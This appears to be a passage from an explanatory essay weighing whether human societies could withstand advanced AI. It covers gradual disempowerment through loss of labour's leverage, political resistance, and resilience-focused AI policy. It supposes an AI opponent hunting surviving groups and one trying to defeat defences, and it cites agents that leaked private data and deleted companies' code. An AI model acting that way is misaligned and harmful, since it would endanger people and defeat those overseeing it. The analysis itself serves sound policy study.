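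The statistical case for survival depends on having many independent groups of people. An AI opponent that searched for them would weaken that case, because all the groups would face the same threat, and having more of them would help mainly by slowing the search. People would also adapt, and might have AI systems of their own. How much those systems helped would depend on whether they were reliable and whether defenders still controlled enough power, factories and communications to use them.

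### No sudden shock to rally against

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control even if no AI ever attacked them. They think economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they depend on people for labour, spending, taxes and military service. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy.

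If AI did most jobs better and more cheaply, this dependence would weaken. Firms that kept people in charge would lose business to firms that did not. A state that got its revenue from taxing AI companies would have less reason to listen to its citizens. The companies could use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which would make the change harder to reverse. In the worst case, people could no longer afford land, energy or food, even though the economy was growing.

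Economic growth could hide the early stages of a gradual disaster, which nobody could date to a particular day. Suppose labour's share of income starts at 60% and falls by two percentage points a year, while the economy grows by 5% a year. After ten years, labour's share has fallen by a third, to 40%, but workers' total pay is about 9% higher than at the start. Total pay does not drop below its starting level until year 17, when labour's share is down to 26%.

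Much of the evidence for human adaptability comes from people who could see the danger. Passengers helped one another after the London bombings, and Americans stayed at home as COVID-19 spread. Groups do worse when they must make sacrifices early to avert an uncertain loss. If AI could do their jobs, workers would also lose the bargaining power that helped them after the Black Death.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that AI extinction scenarios leave out political conflict. Each change reinforces the next, and nobody organises effective opposition. Jedlička expects people to react to what they think AI will do, possibly well before it can do it. Strikes, new political movements or conflict between states could then slow or redirect AI development, or cause a different crisis.

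History supports part of this objection, since Roman commoners won reforms by walking out of the city. But they succeeded partly because the ruling families needed them as soldiers, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to remove this kind of leverage. If both arguments are right, people could probably resist, but only while their work and cooperation still mattered.

### Resilience as AI policy

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that societies will have time to respond to AI. They expect it to spread over decades, as electricity did, because organisations must change how they work before they can use it well. They would rely on resilience more than on restricting who can build powerful AI. Restrictions can fail as soon as one developer evades them, and concentrating AI in a few companies makes everyone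 depend on those companies' safeguards. Stronger cyber defences and better reporting of accidents would help no matter who built the system. Their case is weaker if AI spreads quickly or if its developers lose control of it before others can adapt.

In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a RAND paper published in July, Jackson (2026) makes an economic case for resilience. Jackson borrows the idea of "normal accidents" from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that some failures are inevitable in complex systems whose parts are tightly connected. AI agents add unpredictable behaviour to such systems and can act faster than people can correct them. Jackson cites agents that have leaked private data and deleted companies' code. A country that limits the damage from such accidents could therefore gain more from AI than one that adopts it first.

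Suppose one country earns 10 units a year from AI but loses 4 to accidents. Another country starts three years later, also earns 10 a year and loses only 2. The second country catches up 12 years after the first began, when each has a net gain of 72 units. Jackson's scenarios are also hypothetical, and they deliberately stop short of global catastrophe. They support spending on resilience even if extinction is very unlikely, but they cannot show that the same measures would stop an AI that was trying to defeat them.

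People can learn from small accidents how to prevent larger ones, as long as the same failure does not happen everywhere at once. It is doubtful that firms are learning fast enough. In a 2026 survey by the consultancy Deloitte, which Jackson cites, almost a quarter of companies already using AI said they made at least moderate use of agents, but only one in five said they had a mature system for governing them.
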